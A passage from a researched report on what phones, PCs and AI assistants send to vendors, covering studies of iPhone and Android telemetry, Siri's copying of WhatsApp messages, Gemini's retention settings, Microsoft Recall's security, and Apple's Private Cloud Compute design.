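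On-device processing protects the data better. If an assistant reads a message about a biopsy and adds it to the calendar without contacting a server, the vendor has no copy of the message to hand over, so an order under the CLOUD Act would produce little. The state would have to seize the phone or make the vendor change the software. Changing the software is a larger demand, and Apple resisted such a demand in 2016. More people inside the company would have to know about the change, and outside researchers might notice it.

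But the vendor still ships updates, and most owners install them without knowing what they contain. Xiaomi's list shows that a company may not need an update, because an app can change its behaviour after downloading a small settings file. Public records of system software, such as Google's binary transparency, would probably not reveal such a change.

A state that altered the software on every phone would run a high risk of discovery. It would run much less risk by altering one person's phone, if the vendor can send software or settings to a single device. On-device processing therefore protects most owners from mass collection better than it protects a minister or a dissident from an order aimed at them. NÚKIB divides its advice in roughly the same way, with possible bans for likely targets and closer attention for everyone else.

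## What devices and assistants have been found to send

A government can only make a vendor hand over data that the vendor has or can collect. Vendors describe what they collect in privacy notices and settings, and researchers can check some of those descriptions by recording what a device sends. Much of the detailed public evidence comes from Douglas Leith, a computer scientist at Trinity College Dublin. Most of it concerns telemetry, the data about a device and its use that software sends to its vendor in the background. Telemetry software differs from an assistant that reads messages, but the same companies write both and give owners similar switches for them, so the measurements help show how far an owner can rely on a switch or a privacy notice.

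### How researchers read a phone's traffic

To read a phone's encrypted traffic, Leith connects the phone to a Wi-Fi access point that he controls. Software on the access point impersonates the server the phone is contacting, so the phone encrypts its data in a way the software can decrypt. The software logs the data and passes it on to the real server.

Phones are designed to block this trick, because a criminal could use it too. A server has to prove its identity with a digital certificate, and much system software accepts only particular certificates. Leith therefore has to remove the phone's built-in restrictions (called jailbreaking on an iPhone and rooting on Android) and disable the certificate check. Some manufacturers make this harder. Huawei had stopped supplying the codes that unlock its phones, so Leith and his colleagues opened the case and short-circuited contacts on the circuit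 board. Some of Xiaomi's apps encrypted their data a second time before sending it, so the researchers had to capture the keys while the apps were using them.

The decrypted data is often still hard to read because its values have no labels. A researcher has to work out from the phone's software whether a number is a latitude or a battery level. Leith (2026), in *Decoding What iOS Location Services Send to Apple*, tested whether two AI models could do this for 17 of Apple's message formats. Each model got only three formats entirely right, and most of the mistakes were hard to notice because the incorrect formats still decoded real messages. He had more success when he asked a model to write a decoding tool, which he could then test on formats he had made himself. If other researchers can do the same, such studies should become much quicker.

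Even with better decoding, interception shows what a phone sends but not what the vendor does with the data, and it captures only what happens during the test. An unlocked phone may also behave differently from an ordinary one. Liu, Patras and Leith (2023), in *On the data privacy practices of Android OEMs*, checked for this by comparing the servers that unlocked and ordinary phones contacted. One Samsung diagnostic app made no connections on the unlocked phone, but no connection appeared only on unlocked phones, so their results are more likely to understate the collection than to exaggerate it.

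The data a phone sends falls roughly into identifiers, usage events and content. An identifier is a value that singles out one device or person. Some are permanent, such as the IMEI, a number that mobile networks use to recognise a handset, while the owner can reset others, such as Google's advertising ID. A usage event records something the owner did, such as opening an app at 9.14 and closing it two minutes later. Content includes the words of a message, a voice recording or a search. An identifier reveals little by itself, but it lets a vendor join thousands of separate events into one person's history.

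### The iPhone and the Pixel in 2021

*Mobile Handset Privacy* (Leith, 2021) compared an iPhone 8 with a Google Pixel 2. Leith imitated a busy but privacy-conscious owner who declines to share data when asked but leaves every other setting alone. He recorded what each phone sent when it started up after a factory reset, when it was idle, and when he inserted a SIM card, opened the settings, switched location on or off, or logged in to the app store.

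Both phones sent telemetry even though the user had declined to share it. Both also sent their maker the IMEI, the hardware serial number, the SIM's serial number and the phone number, even before the user had logged in to any account. The iPhone also sent the Wi-Fi addresses of nearby devices and, if location was on, its GPS position.

Leith found that the idle iPhone contacted Apple every 264 seconds on average and the idle Pixel contacted Google every 255 seconds, which works out to about 327 and 339 contacts a day. Some contacts have a harmless purpose, such as checking for updates, but each one reveals the phone's internet address, which indicates roughly where it is. A company that kept all these addresses could follow an owner's movements from home to work and back.

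While idle, the Pixel sent about 1 megabyte every 12 hours and the iPhone about 52 kilobytes. Leith's widely repeated finding that Google collects around 20 times as much data as Apple comes from these measurements. His totals for all American users are too low. By his own inputs, Apple would receive about 5.9 terabytes every 12 hours, not 5.8 gigabytes, and Google about 129 terabytes, not 1.3. The error does not affect the measurements from the two phones.

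Google said that flaws in the method had skewed the comparison. Leith found that Google's figures included the addressing information and acknowledgements that accompany any internet traffic, whereas he had counted only the data being carried, which makes more sense for a study of privacy. Apple did not answer his three emails, but after publication it told The Record (2021) that the report "conflates a number of items" and that the company does not collect data linked to individuals without their "knowledge or consent". This claim is hard to reconcile with a phone that sends its serial number after the owner has declined to share analytics, unless Apple counts acceptance of its general terms as consent.

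Google's switch for usage and diagnostics was misleading, though a warning beside it said the phone would still send information needed for "essential services" such as updates and security. Few owners would guess how much information Google considered essential. Leith found no way for iPhone owners to opt out.

### Four manufacturers' versions of Android

Phone manufacturers add their own software to Android, and that software can collect data too. In *Android Mobile OS Snooping By Samsung, Xiaomi, Huawei and Realme Handsets* (October 2021), Liu, Patras and Leith reported similar tests on European models from those four companies. They also tested LineageOS and /e/OS, two versions of Android that volunteers and small developers maintain. They again declined every request to share data. They left the phones idle for several days, made calls, sent texts, and created an account with the manufacturer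 where they could.

| Phone | Permanent identifiers the maker received | Use of the phone that the software recorded | Who received the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung Galaxy S9 | IMEI, serial number | Screens viewed in some Samsung apps, calls made and received | Samsung and its partners |
| Xiaomi Redmi Note 9 | IMEI, device ID, a scrambled Wi-Fi address | Every app window opened, and for how long | Xiaomi |
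| Realme 6 Pro | IMEI, device ID | Events in one system app | Realme's partner Heytap |
| Huawei P10 Lite | Serial number, device certificate | Each app in which the owner typed, when, and how many characters | Microsoft, which supplied the keyboard |
| /e/OS | None | None | Nobody |

Xiaomi's log was the most intrusive. It showed when the owner made a phone call and how long the call lasted, or how often they opened a dating app, though it did not contain the words of any message. The phone sent the log to servers in Singapore, to which Lithuania's investigators had found Xiaomi's browser also sending data. Xiaomi attached permanent identifiers to the log, so the owner could not unlink it from the phone even by resetting the phone.

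Most of the phones also sent a list of the apps installed on them. A prayer app, a period tracker or a mental health app can reveal something the owner has told nobody. Google restricts which apps in its store can collect such lists, but the restrictions don't cover the manufacturers' own system apps.

These results show no consistent difference between Chinese phones and others. The phone from Realme, a Chinese company, recorded less of what its owner did than Samsung's phone did. The most detailed log on the Huawei phone went to an American company. Each of the four phones sent Google at least ten times as much data as it sent its manufacturer. Governments that worry about a vendor's country have reason to care about Xiaomi's log, but they could not have predicted that log from Xiaomi's country alone. Models sold outside Europe may behave differently.

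The /e/OS phone sent essentially nothing, which shows that a phone can work without this data collection. However, this was partly because it left out Google's own services, which many popular apps depend on.

Only Huawei and Google responded before publication. Google confirmed that owners could not opt out of the data its services collect, and later told the news site BleepingComputer that this is how modern smartphones work. The manufacturers publish no documentation of what these connections are for, so much of the collection was undisclosed. Some settings were also misleading. The Xiaomi phone still sent data after the researchers had switched off the automatic sending of diagnostic data and the "User Experience Programme". Owners of the Samsung, Xiaomi and Realme phones could reset the advertising ID, but the software sent the new ID alongside a permanent identifier, which let the recipient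 connect it to the old one.

### What Google stores on an Android phone

A company can also put identifiers on a phone and read them later, as websites do with cookies. In *Cookies, Identifiers and Other Data That Google Silently Stores on Android Handsets*, Leith (2025) reset a Pixel 7, left it idle for about 24 hours, and then logged in to Google's app store, ran a few searches and opened some of Google's apps.

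Google's servers had stored most of the identifiers before Leith opened anything. These included the Android ID, which identifies the phone in many later messages to Google. After he logged in, Google also stored an advertising cookie linked to his account. Search results in the app store included links that report to Google when the owner views or taps an advert. When Leith repeated the test with the data-sharing options left on, Google stored much the same data. He found no request for consent and no opt-out.

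Nearly all of this collection was undisclosed. Google had published explanations of only two of the cookies, and those explanations were written for web browsers. Leith sent Google his findings before publication. Google declined to comment on the legal side, pointed out no errors and did not answer when he asked whether it planned any changes.

### Two studies of the iPhone in 2026

*Poor Privacy Practices Of The Apple App Store* (Leith, 2026) found that the App Store sends Apple a record of each search, tap and page view, along with identifiers for the user and the device. Apple offers no way to switch this off. Leith could still search for and install apps after blocking these records, so the store can work without sending them.

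He also objected that Apple used sensitive searches to choose adverts. After he turned off personalised ads, a search for gay dating apps still brought up an advert for one. The store could have matched the advert to the words he had just typed, so this does not prove that Apple keeps a profile of the user's sexuality. But Apple received the search with the user's identity attached, so the user has to trust Apple not to build such a profile.

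In his other 2026 study, on location, Leith recorded what an iPhone sent for 27 hours with location off and 16 days with location on, then took the phone on four commutes by car. This time the results were partly reassuring, because none of the messages from Apple's location services contained an Apple account, a serial number or anything else that directly identified the owner or the phone.

Even with location off, the phone sent Apple the address of the Wi-Fi router it was using 97 times in 27 hours. Apple keeps a large database of router locations, and if it knows where that router is, the address places the phone within tens of metres. The phone also sent telemetry 88 times in the same period, although Leith had chosen "Don't Share" for analytics. Daily records sent later, with location on, carried random identifiers that stayed the same for at least 106 days. The router address and those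 identifiers are the clearest examples of undisclosed collection in the study, because Apple's public documents mention neither.

With location on, the phone sent Apple precise positions and the times the owner arrived at and left a place. During the commutes it also uploaded GPS positions, air pressure and signs of whether the owner was walking or driving, up to 13 hours after collecting them. The setup process included no question about this, though Apple says on its website that it collects some of this data anonymously to improve traffic information.

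Leith compared seven of Apple's statements with what he measured. Most were incomplete or did not cover the data he saw, and he judged that his measurements contradicted only one. In that statement, from 2019, Apple wrote that handling "Significant Locations" on the phone keeps Apple from learning an owner's "pattern of life". But the phone was sending Apple details of visits in a form its servers could read. Leith's conclusion assumes that the software sending this data is part of Significant Locations, which seems likely from its name and function. Apple does not explain which telemetry its analytics switch covers, so Leith could not decide whether the switch was misleading, and owners cannot tell either.

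Both 2026 studies used an iPhone 8 with iOS 16, software several years old. Leith found that iOS 27 still declares all 739 location message fields he had seen, unchanged. New iPhones can therefore send the same data, though he could not confirm that they do.

### The people who listened to recordings

The first big dispute about what assistants collect was over people listening to the recordings. In July 2019 the Belgian broadcaster VRT obtained more than 1,000 Google Assistant recordings from a contractor paid to transcribe them. The assistant had made 153 of them by mistake, when nobody had clearly said the wake phrase. Later that month The Guardian reported that contractors grading Siri's responses for Apple heard medical conversations, drug deals and couples having sex.

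Google said its reviewers listened to about 0.2% of recordings, and Apple said it used less than 1% of daily Siri requests. Both said they did not link the recordings to users' accounts. This gives limited protection when the speaker says a name or address aloud, as some did on the recordings VRT heard.

The accidental recordings were a bug that no company has fully solved, because a device that listens for a phrase will sometimes mistake other sounds for it. The human review was a separate, deliberate practice that neither Apple nor Google had clearly told owners about. Both suspended it that summer. Apple apologised in August and made the storage of recordings for review opt-in. Google also began requiring owners to agree before it used their audio for review.

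The lawsuits took much longer to settle. Apple agreed to pay $95 million, at most $20 per device, in a settlement that became public in January 2025. Google agreed to pay $68 million a year later. Both denied wrongdoing. Some of the people suing said they had seen adverts for things they had only talked about near their devices, and Apple denied using Siri data that way. Because the companies settled, no trial tested the claim, and the payments are not evidence that it is true.

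### What Siri sent about WhatsApp messages

In the closest test of how an assistant handles private messages, Yoav Magid, a researcher at Lumia Security, intercepted Siri's traffic on a Mac with Apple Intelligence switched on and published the results as *AppleStorm* (Magid, 2025). Lumia sells products that monitor how companies use AI, so it has a commercial interest in alarming results, but Magid described his tools and showed some of the decoded data.

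In one test, a user asked Siri, "What is the weather today?" Siri sent Apple his precise location and a list of the weather apps on the computer, including one inside a simulated Windows machine. When he asked about email, Siri sent a list of his email apps. The traffic also contained the names of open apps and of audio that was playing.

He then asked Siri to send a WhatsApp message. Siri sent Apple the text and the recipient's phone number, even after he switched off the setting that lets Siri learn from WhatsApp. When he blocked Siri from reaching Apple's servers, WhatsApp still delivered the message, so Apple did not need the copy to carry out the request. The same happened with iMessage.

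The copy went to Siri's older servers, not to Private Cloud Compute. CyberScoop's *Research reveals possible privacy gaps in Apple Intelligence’s data handling* (2025) reverses the two in one paragraph. Magid points out that the user cannot tell which servers a request will go to, or which of Apple's two privacy policies will apply. When he asked Siri to pass a question to ChatGPT, Siri also sent a copy of the question to its own servers.

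Lumia reported these findings to Apple in February 2025. By Magid's account, Apple acknowledged the problem in March and said it would work on a fix, but in July it blamed how other companies' apps used SiriKit, its tool for connecting apps to Siri. Magid tested that explanation by building a small messaging app from Apple's own instructions, and Siri sent those messages to Apple too. It is difficult to blame WhatsApp when the same thing happened with this app and with iMessage. Apple told CyberScoop that it "respectfully disagrees" with the research and that its policies already disclose the practice.

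Apple is partly right. It discloses in its privacy notices that Siri may send the owner's location and the names of installed apps, and that requests to Siri can go to Apple. A dictated message is a request. But someone who switches off learning from WhatsApp could easily think that this keeps their WhatsApp messages away from Apple, so the setting is misleading. Whether the unnecessary copy was also a bug depends on which of Apple's two answers is correct.

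When a user dictated or typed a WhatsApp message to Siri, Siri copied it before WhatsApp encrypted it, which gave Apple the text and the recipient's number. Siri did not break WhatsApp's encryption or read the user's existing chats, so the finding is narrower than some headlines suggested. Magid tested the 2025 version of Siri, and Apple has since rebuilt much of the assistant.

### Gemini's activity settings

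Google's changes to Gemini differ from the other cases because Google announced them itself. In June 2025 it emailed Android users that from 7 July Gemini would be able to help them use Phone, Messages and WhatsApp whether their Gemini Apps Activity setting was on or off. Until then, turning the setting off had also disabled these functions.

Many readers took this to mean that Google was overriding their choice. Google replied that the change helped people who wanted to send a text through Gemini without having their chats used to improve its AI. It did help them, but anyone who had relied on the setting to keep Gemini out of their messaging apps now had to find a different switch, and the email did not explain clearly where it was. Google disclosed the practice, but changing what an existing setting does can mislead people as much as wording a setting badly.

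Google later renamed the setting Keep Activity. In early November 2026 it was on by default for adults with personal accounts, according to the anoni.net community's *Scope and opt-out of model training on Gemini personal account chats* (2026). While it was on, Google used chats to train its models and passed some to human reviewers. Google deletes chats after 18 months unless the user changes the period, but it keeps reviewed chats for up to three years. A separate setting, off by default, controls whether Google trains on audio and recordings from Gemini Live, the spoken version of the assistant.

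When Keep Activity was off, Google did not use chats for training and kept them for 72 hours. Dellinger (2026) reported in *Google to Keep AI Chat Logs for Two Months* that in November Google raised that limit to as much as two months. The new limit also covers temporary chats, which people may choose because they expect them to disappear.

Google did not answer questions about why it will keep Gemini chats for two months instead of 72 hours, according to the Ukrainian news report *Google зберігатиме чати Gemini протягом 2 місяців, замість 72 годин* (Сизов, 2026). It pointed instead to a blog post about responding to users, processing feedback and protecting its services. OpenAI may keep temporary ChatGPT chats for up to 30 days, and Anthropic keeps incognito chats with Claude for 30 days by default. Protection against misuse is a plausible reason to keep chats for longer than three days,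 but Google has not explained why it needs twice as long as its competitors.

The same update lets Gemini users keep their chat history and still refuse to let Google train on it (McNeal, 2026, *Google now lets Gemini users opt out of AI training*). Previously one switch, Keep Activity, controlled both. Both new settings will be off for people who had turned it off.

Turning off Keep Activity, Gemini's history setting, does not necessarily stop people at Google from seeing a chat. Google (2026) said in May that it still used these chats to protect itself, its users and the public, "including with help from human reviewers". Google discloses all of this, and the owner can read about it before using Gemini, but "off" is a misleading word for a setting that leaves a copy with Google for up to two months. If someone asks Gemini to text a friend, the wording could presumably stay on Google's servers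 long after the message has disappeared from both phones.

### Measuring the newest assistants

Neither Leith nor Magid tested Siri AI, Gemini Intelligence or Samsung's Galaxy AI. Siri AI is particularly hard to test on the iPhone, because it needs a recent phone and iOS 27, and Leith reports that no jailbreak exists for iOS versions later than the one he used. Testing it may be easier on a Mac, where Magid's approach has already worked once. Google's Pixel phones are easier to unlock, so Gemini is probably the most practical of the three to study. Samsung disables some secure storage on unlocked phones, so AI features that depend on it might stop working during the test.

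Chinese assistants need the same scrutiny. The Nanfang institute's study of six handsets did not measure what the phones' agents sent. Doubao sends screenshots to ByteDance's servers in normal operation, but a researcher would have to decrypt its traffic to find out what else it sends with them.

Assistants are also harder to test than telemetry. An idle phone sends much the same data every few minutes, so a few days of recording are fairly representative. What an assistant sends depends on what the owner asks, what is on the screen and whether the software determines that it needs a server. Magid found the WhatsApp copies because he tried sending a WhatsApp message, and would have missed them if he had asked only about the weather.

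## Whether keeping data on the device removes the risk

If an assistant did all its work on the device, researchers such as Leith and Magid would have nothing to intercept, and the vendor would have no copy to hand to a government. But a searchable record of what someone has read and written is valuable to anyone who gets into the device.

Microsoft's Recall is the best case for testing the claim that keeping data on the device removes the risk. It probably records more than any other built-in feature, and it stores the record on the computer. One researcher has also publicly extracted its data twice, once before Microsoft redesigned it and once after.

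### What Recall records

Microsoft doesn't say exactly how many seconds pass between Recall's pictures of the screen. *TotalRecall* (Brinkmann, 2024) put the interval at five seconds in June 2024, though Microsoft may have changed it since. At that rate, eight hours of constantly changing screens would produce up to 5,760 pictures. The real number should be much lower because Recall saves a new picture only when the screen changes, so someone who reads one page for ten minutes without scrolling adds one picture instead of 120.

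To make the thousands of pictures searchable, software on the computer reads the text in each one. It also turns text and images into vectors, which are lists of numbers that are similar when the meanings are similar. A search for "red barn" can then find a picture of a barn even if neither word was on the screen. Willison (2024), a programmer who writes about AI, noted that the first version appeared to use only this numerical matching, without a large language model. Recall also stores the time, the window's title and how long the owner spent in each app.

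Recall doesn't record sound or continuous video. On a computer with 512 gigabytes of storage, Windows sets aside 75 gigabytes for Recall's screenshots. Unless someone sets a time limit, Windows deletes the oldest ones only when that space is full.

### The design of May 2024

The version of Recall that Microsoft first announced stored the text it recognised in an ordinary database file in the user's folder. Any program the logged-in user ran, including malware, could read that file even if the disk was encrypted, because Windows decrypts files for the user's programs.

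In *Stealing everything you've ever typed or viewed on your own Windows PC*, the security researcher Beaumont described how he got Recall running on an unsupported computer before the software was released. He then tried to steal his own data with an infostealer, a common type of malware that collects passwords for criminals to sell. Microsoft's security software detected the infostealer but took more than ten minutes to deal with it, and by then the infostealer had already taken the Recall data.

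Beaumont also found that several days of the text took up only about 90 kilobytes. If "several" means three, a year would come to about 11 megabytes, roughly the size of a few phone photos. The screenshots took more space but were no better protected. Alexander Hagenah, who works for the company that runs the Swiss stock exchange, released a tool called TotalRecall to demonstrate the problem. It took at most two seconds to collect a day of screenshots, according to Malwarebytes' *Microsoft Recall snapshots can be easily grabbed with TotalRecall tool*.

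The database kept messages that the owner had deleted and messages set to disappear. It could also expose people who had never used Recall. If an insurance clerk looked up customers' records with Recall running, a thief could rebuild those records from the clerk's computer. The insurer might never find out, because nobody had broken into its systems.

Beaumont and Hagenah's tests show that keeping data on the device guarantees little security by itself, since Microsoft's statement that the data stayed on the computer was also true of the version they tested. That version was unreleased, so the results don't show that criminals had stolen from any customers.

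### What Microsoft changed

In June 2024, Microsoft limited Recall to volunteers who test early versions of Windows. That September, its *Update on Recall security and privacy architecture* (2024) explained the new design. In April 2025, Microsoft released Recall for Copilot+ PCs, which have a chip for running AI models.

Microsoft made Recall opt-in and let owners remove it completely. On computers that an employer manages, Recall is absent by default. An administrator can allow it but can't start saving screenshots on an employee's behalf.

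Recall now encrypts each picture with its own key. The Trusted Platform Module, a security chip in the computer, protects the keys and ties them to the owner's sign-in. Someone who copies the files can't decrypt them, and neither can another person with an account on the same computer.

The search also has to read the pictures, so Microsoft moved decryption and searching into an enclave, an area of memory that a layer of software beneath Windows keeps separate from everything else. Even an administrator or the core of Windows shouldn't be able to read what's inside.

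To open Recall, the owner has to sign in with Windows Hello, Microsoft's face and fingerprint system. This access expires after a while, and Recall limits how quickly a program can make requests. After setup, a PIN also works, so that a broken camera or fingerprint reader doesn't lock the owner out. The face and fingerprint checks therefore don't keep out someone who knows the PIN.

Finally, Microsoft extended Recall's filters. The first version skipped private browsing in Microsoft's Edge browser but not in Chrome. The current version skips it in both, and in Firefox and Opera. The filter for sensitive screens looks for passwords, national identity numbers and card numbers. A message about a biopsy contains none of these, so Recall would presumably save it. The owner can list websites to skip, but Microsoft warns that parts of them may still be saved, for example when they appear in the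 browser's history or are embedded in another page.

A Microsoft team spent months trying to break Recall's new design, and an outside security firm also tested it. Microsoft did not name the firm or disclose its findings. In April 2025, the University of Pennsylvania's security office still "strongly urged" the university's administrators to disable Recall, according to GeekWire (2026).

### Hagenah's second tool

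Hagenah tested the redesigned version of Recall and called its encryption sound, but in 2026 he found a weakness in how it displays stored pictures. When the owner looks at a picture, the enclave has to release a decrypted copy to the program that draws Recall's timeline on the screen, and that program has no comparable protection. Once the owner has signed in, other software running under the same account can access the data there without administrator rights.

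Even if the owner rarely opens Recall, malware can make the genuine Windows sign-in prompt appear, as Tech Brew's *Is it time to recall Windows 11?* (2026) explains, and an owner who is used to such prompts may well sign in. Hagenah also found that an ordinary program could obtain some screenshots and descriptive data without a sign-in, and could delete the stored data.

Beaumont tested the current version separately. He wrote in a short post on 11 March that a program running as the user could read the database and that no security software had raised an alert, according to CSO Online's *Microsoft’s Windows Recall still allows silent data extraction* (2026). In the lines that CSO Online quotes, he doesn't say whether he had signed in to Recall first, so the post supports Hagenah's conclusion but doesn't confirm every part of it.

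Hagenah sent Microsoft his findings and source code on 6 March. Microsoft closed the case on 3 April and told him the behaviour was within Recall's "current, documented security design", according to iTnews' *Microsoft says new Windows Recall bypass isn't a vulnerability*. David Weston, a Microsoft security executive, said the tool did not bypass a security boundary or gain unauthorised access, according to Pureinfotech's *Windows 11 Recall tool exposes data risks*.

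The two sides are using different security boundaries. Microsoft's main boundary is the user account. Microsoft designed Windows to let one person's programs interact with each other, which antivirus software depends on. Windows therefore treats a program the owner runs as the owner for most purposes. By that rule, Recall worked correctly when it released the data to the owner's account after the owner signed in.

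Hagenah wants Recall's pictures isolated from the owner's other programs until they reach the display. He told CSO Online that Microsoft could block his particular method fairly easily by protecting the program that draws the timeline. A lasting fix would be harder, because Recall would have to draw the pictures inside a protected area so that no ordinary program received the decrypted data.

Microsoft's position fits the way Windows has long worked, and its 2024 explanation did call Recall's interface "untrusted". But the same explanation said that the expiring permission "restricts attempts by latent malware" to exploit the owner's sign-in. The ruling is defensible on the wording, since "restricts" is weaker than "prevents", though most people would have taken the explanation to mean that malware on their computer could not copy the whole archive. Microsoft also relies on the permission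 expiring, but Windows Central's *The vault is solid, the delivery truck is not* reports that the tool's access can last long after the owner stops using Recall. If so, the time limit protects less than Microsoft suggests.

Malware running as the owner can do serious harm even without Recall, because it can copy files, steal saved passwords and take its own screenshots. But those screenshots capture only what appears after the malware arrives. With Recall, it could also see the previous months, including web pages the owner never saved and messages that have since disappeared.

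| Who wants the pictures | Design of May 2024 | Current design |
|---|---|---|
| A thief with a switched-off laptop | Disk encryption, if it was on | Disk encryption, plus keys tied to the owner's sign-in |
| Another user of the same computer | Beaumont said he could demonstrate access from a second account | Cannot decrypt them |
| Malware running as the owner | Could copy everything at any time | Can copy everything after the owner signs in to Recall, and a little before |
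| Someone who knows the owner's PIN | Could log in and open Recall | Can probably still do so, using the PIN as a fallback |

The redesign has therefore helped, though least against the kind of attacker that prompted it. It has also reduced the number of possible victims, because owners have to opt in to Recall and, as GeekWire reported in April 2026, fewer than 10% of Windows 11 computers could run it. GeekWire also reported that criminals had already written code to steal Recall's pictures, but it named no attack or victim. Hagenah said he had published his tool so that security companies could learn to detect the method before criminals adopted it. He considers targeted surveillance a realistic use of the method.

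### Recall since the ruling

Microsoft does not appear to have changed its position on Hagenah's finding. Recall remained available on Copilot+ PCs in October 2026, although Microsoft and its partners are dropping that brand name (Giret, 2026, *Microsoft and its PC Partners Are Phasing Out the "Copilot+" Brand*). The Brave browser and Signal both block Recall from capturing their windows.

Reports since January have said that Microsoft is reconsidering Recall, mainly because it hasn't worked as well as the company hoped. *Microsoft's Project Pantheon could be the Recall alternative Windows 11 needs* (Huculak, 2026) describes a test version of an unannounced app that could be one direction the company takes. Pantheon stores only the pages, files and screenshots that the owner chooses to save. Nothing confirms that it will replace Recall.

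The owner would know what was in Pantheon, and it would hold far less than Recall, so a thief who got into the computer would find less. But the test version can send material to AI models in the cloud, and it includes a connection through which other companies' assistants could read what the owner has saved. More companies might therefore receive a copy of the data than with Recall.

Other companies seem to like the original idea. OpenAI has added an optional feature to ChatGPT on the Mac that remembers what the owner does on the computer, according to Windows Central's *ChatGPT adds Windows 11's most hated feature to Mac*.

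### What local storage does protect

Recall's problems are a poor reason to move the same pictures to a server. An attacker who breaks into a company's server may get millions of people's records at once, but has to break into each computer separately to get pictures stored locally. The vendor also can't train its models on pictures it never receives, or later use them for advertising.

Beaumont's infostealer test complicates the point about separate computers, because criminals spread the same malware to huge numbers of people and automatically collect whatever it finds. A local store that any program can read is therefore open to a kind of bulk collection too. Microsoft's redesign makes this harder, since the malware now needs each owner to sign in. Keeping the data local protects it from the vendor and from orders to the vendor, but protection from criminals depends mostly on how well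 the device separates one program from another.

Data stored on the device can also leave it. In the European Economic Area, owners can export their Recall pictures to another app or website, once or continuously. Microsoft encrypts the exported pictures and reminds owners every 30 days that continuous export is on, but the service that receives the pictures also gets the code to decrypt them. Recall also occasionally goes online to fetch the icons of websites in its pictures. This reveals much less than an export does, but it means that Recall doesn't work entirely offline, even though it stores and analyses the pictures on the device.

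### Malware, partners and police on phones

The app sandbox already gives phones something close to the boundary Hagenah wants. A malicious game can't read the central index or reach into the program that displays results from it. On Android, though, the game could still read the assistant's answers off the screen if the owner granted it the accessibility permission.

Phone indexes also hold less than Recall does. They mostly contain text that apps submit and still store themselves, whereas Recall records things that might otherwise not have been saved. How much danger an index adds depends on who is using it.

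The most capable spyware, such as the Pegasus software that the Israeli company NSO Group sells to governments, takes over the operating system and escapes the sandbox, so it can already read messages and switch on the microphone. An index would add little to what the spyware can get from the apps, but it could save time, because each app stores messages in its own format and an index collects text from many apps in one place. An attacker who expected the spyware to be discovered quickly could copy the index first.

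The assistant may add more to the risk from a partner who knows the passcode. The partner can already open the messaging apps, but reading years of conversations takes hours and the owner might notice. An assistant could answer "When did she last write to her sister about moving out?" within minutes. The partner needs no technical skill and doesn't have to know which app to look in. The assistant's history may also show that the owner has asked about, for example, a lawyer or a shelter.

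Beaumont reported in 2024 that privacy specialists were extremely worried about Recall in homes with domestic abuse. Their concern applies to phones as well, and encryption offers little protection because a phone treats anyone with the passcode as the owner. Excluding an app from the assistant would help, unless an abusive partner turned it back on in the settings. A new passcode would help more, but changing it may itself be dangerous for someone living with an abuser.

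Police have less need of the assistant's search, because once they have the passcode, or a tool that exploits a flaw in the phone, their forensic software can copy the messages, photos and location records and build its own index. The assistant can still give them more evidence. An index entry that an app's developer failed to delete could preserve text, as the notification database did in the FBI's Signal case. The assistant's history is also new evidence, since it shows what the owner wanted to know and when.

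If any program can erase Recall's data without a sign-in, as Hagenah found, a suspect could destroy evidence. Malware that had planted incriminating material on the computer could also erase the record of how it got there, and an innocent owner might then lose the evidence that would have cleared them.

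## Whether cloud processing can be kept private from the vendor

An assistant may send some personal data to a server even if the owner is content to keep everything on the device. The largest language models can have trillions of parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), according to *How To Think About End-To-End Encryption and AI* (Knodel, Fábrega and colleagues, 2025). A phone has room only for smaller, weaker models. When an assistant needs a larger one, it sends the request to a data centre, along with any messages or screen text needed to answer it.

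End-to-end encryption can't hide a request from the company answering it, because the model has to process unencrypted text. Apple, Google and Meta therefore rely on trusted execution environments (TEEs), protected areas inside a server. The processor typically encrypts a TEE's memory and blocks the rest of the machine, including the administrator's software, from accessing it. The processor also signs an attestation, a statement of which software is running inside the TEE, so a phone can check that software before sending anything.

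### How a device decides what to send

In *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026) reverse-engineered the background program that chose between the small model on a Mac or iPhone and Apple's Private Cloud Compute servers. The program chose according to the type of task. Proofreading, rewriting and making pictures stayed on the device. Summarising a text, turning it into a table or suggesting a reply to an email went to a server. The program did not show the owner which it had chosen, and Apple offered no setting to use only the local model.

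They also write that once a user switches on Apple's AI features, all the user's emails go to a server for summarising. But their results list the automatic inbox previews as local, so this probably applies only to summaries the user requests.

Siri AI can decide on a server where to process a request. Apple says in its October 2026 privacy notice that Private Cloud Compute analyses the request and works out how to answer it, which may mean leaving the work to the device. A request may therefore be sent to a server even when the phone could have handled it.

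### One request, step by step

Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* explains what should happen after an iPhone sends the service of the same name a request, such as the earlier one to put a friend's biopsy in the calendar.

The phone already holds anonymous tokens that show it may use the service. Apple knew which phone it was issuing the first token to, but it used a blind signature, signing the token without seeing the number inside, so it can't recognise the token later. The phone trades that token for a batch of single-use ones and attaches one to each request.

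To find a server, the phone goes through a relay run by another company. The relay receives the phone's internet address but can't read the request. Apple's load balancer, which distributes requests among servers, then returns a small group of servers that are probably free. It has no information that identifies the user, so it can't direct one person's requests to a server that someone has tampered with.

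Each server presents its attestation, which includes a fingerprint calculated from the server's code. Altering the code would change the fingerprint. The phone sends data only if it finds the same fingerprint in a public log of the releases Apple has approved. Apple can add entries to the log, but outsiders could tell if it removed one.

If it finds a match, the phone encrypts the request so that only those servers can read it. One of them decrypts the request, works out the date and time of the appointment, sends back an encrypted answer and then deletes the request. As a precaution, the software regularly clears the memory it has been using, and the server changes the encryption key for its storage whenever it restarts, which makes anything left there unreadable.

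Deletion is the hardest step for outsiders to confirm. Dittmar and colleagues point out that no encryption scheme can force a server to delete data it has read. The phone can verify that the server is running a particular software release, but someone still has to study that release to check whether it deletes the data.

### Apple's five requirements

Apple set five requirements for the system.

| Requirement | What it means | What enforces it |
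|---|---|---|
| Stateless computation | The server uses personal data only to answer the request and keeps none of it | Deletion after each answer, recycled memory, new storage keys at every restart |
| Enforceable guarantees | Technical limits protect the data, not company policy | The server runs only code Apple has signed, and equipment outside it has no keys to the requests |
| No privileged runtime access | Apple's staff can't look inside, even during an outage | The server has no remote login, debugging tools or general-purpose logging |
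| Non-targetability | Nobody can go after one person's data without attacking the whole system | The relay, anonymous tokens, limited groups of servers, inspection of the hardware |
| Verifiable transparency | Researchers can confirm that the servers run the software they inspected | Attestation, the public log, published copies of the software |

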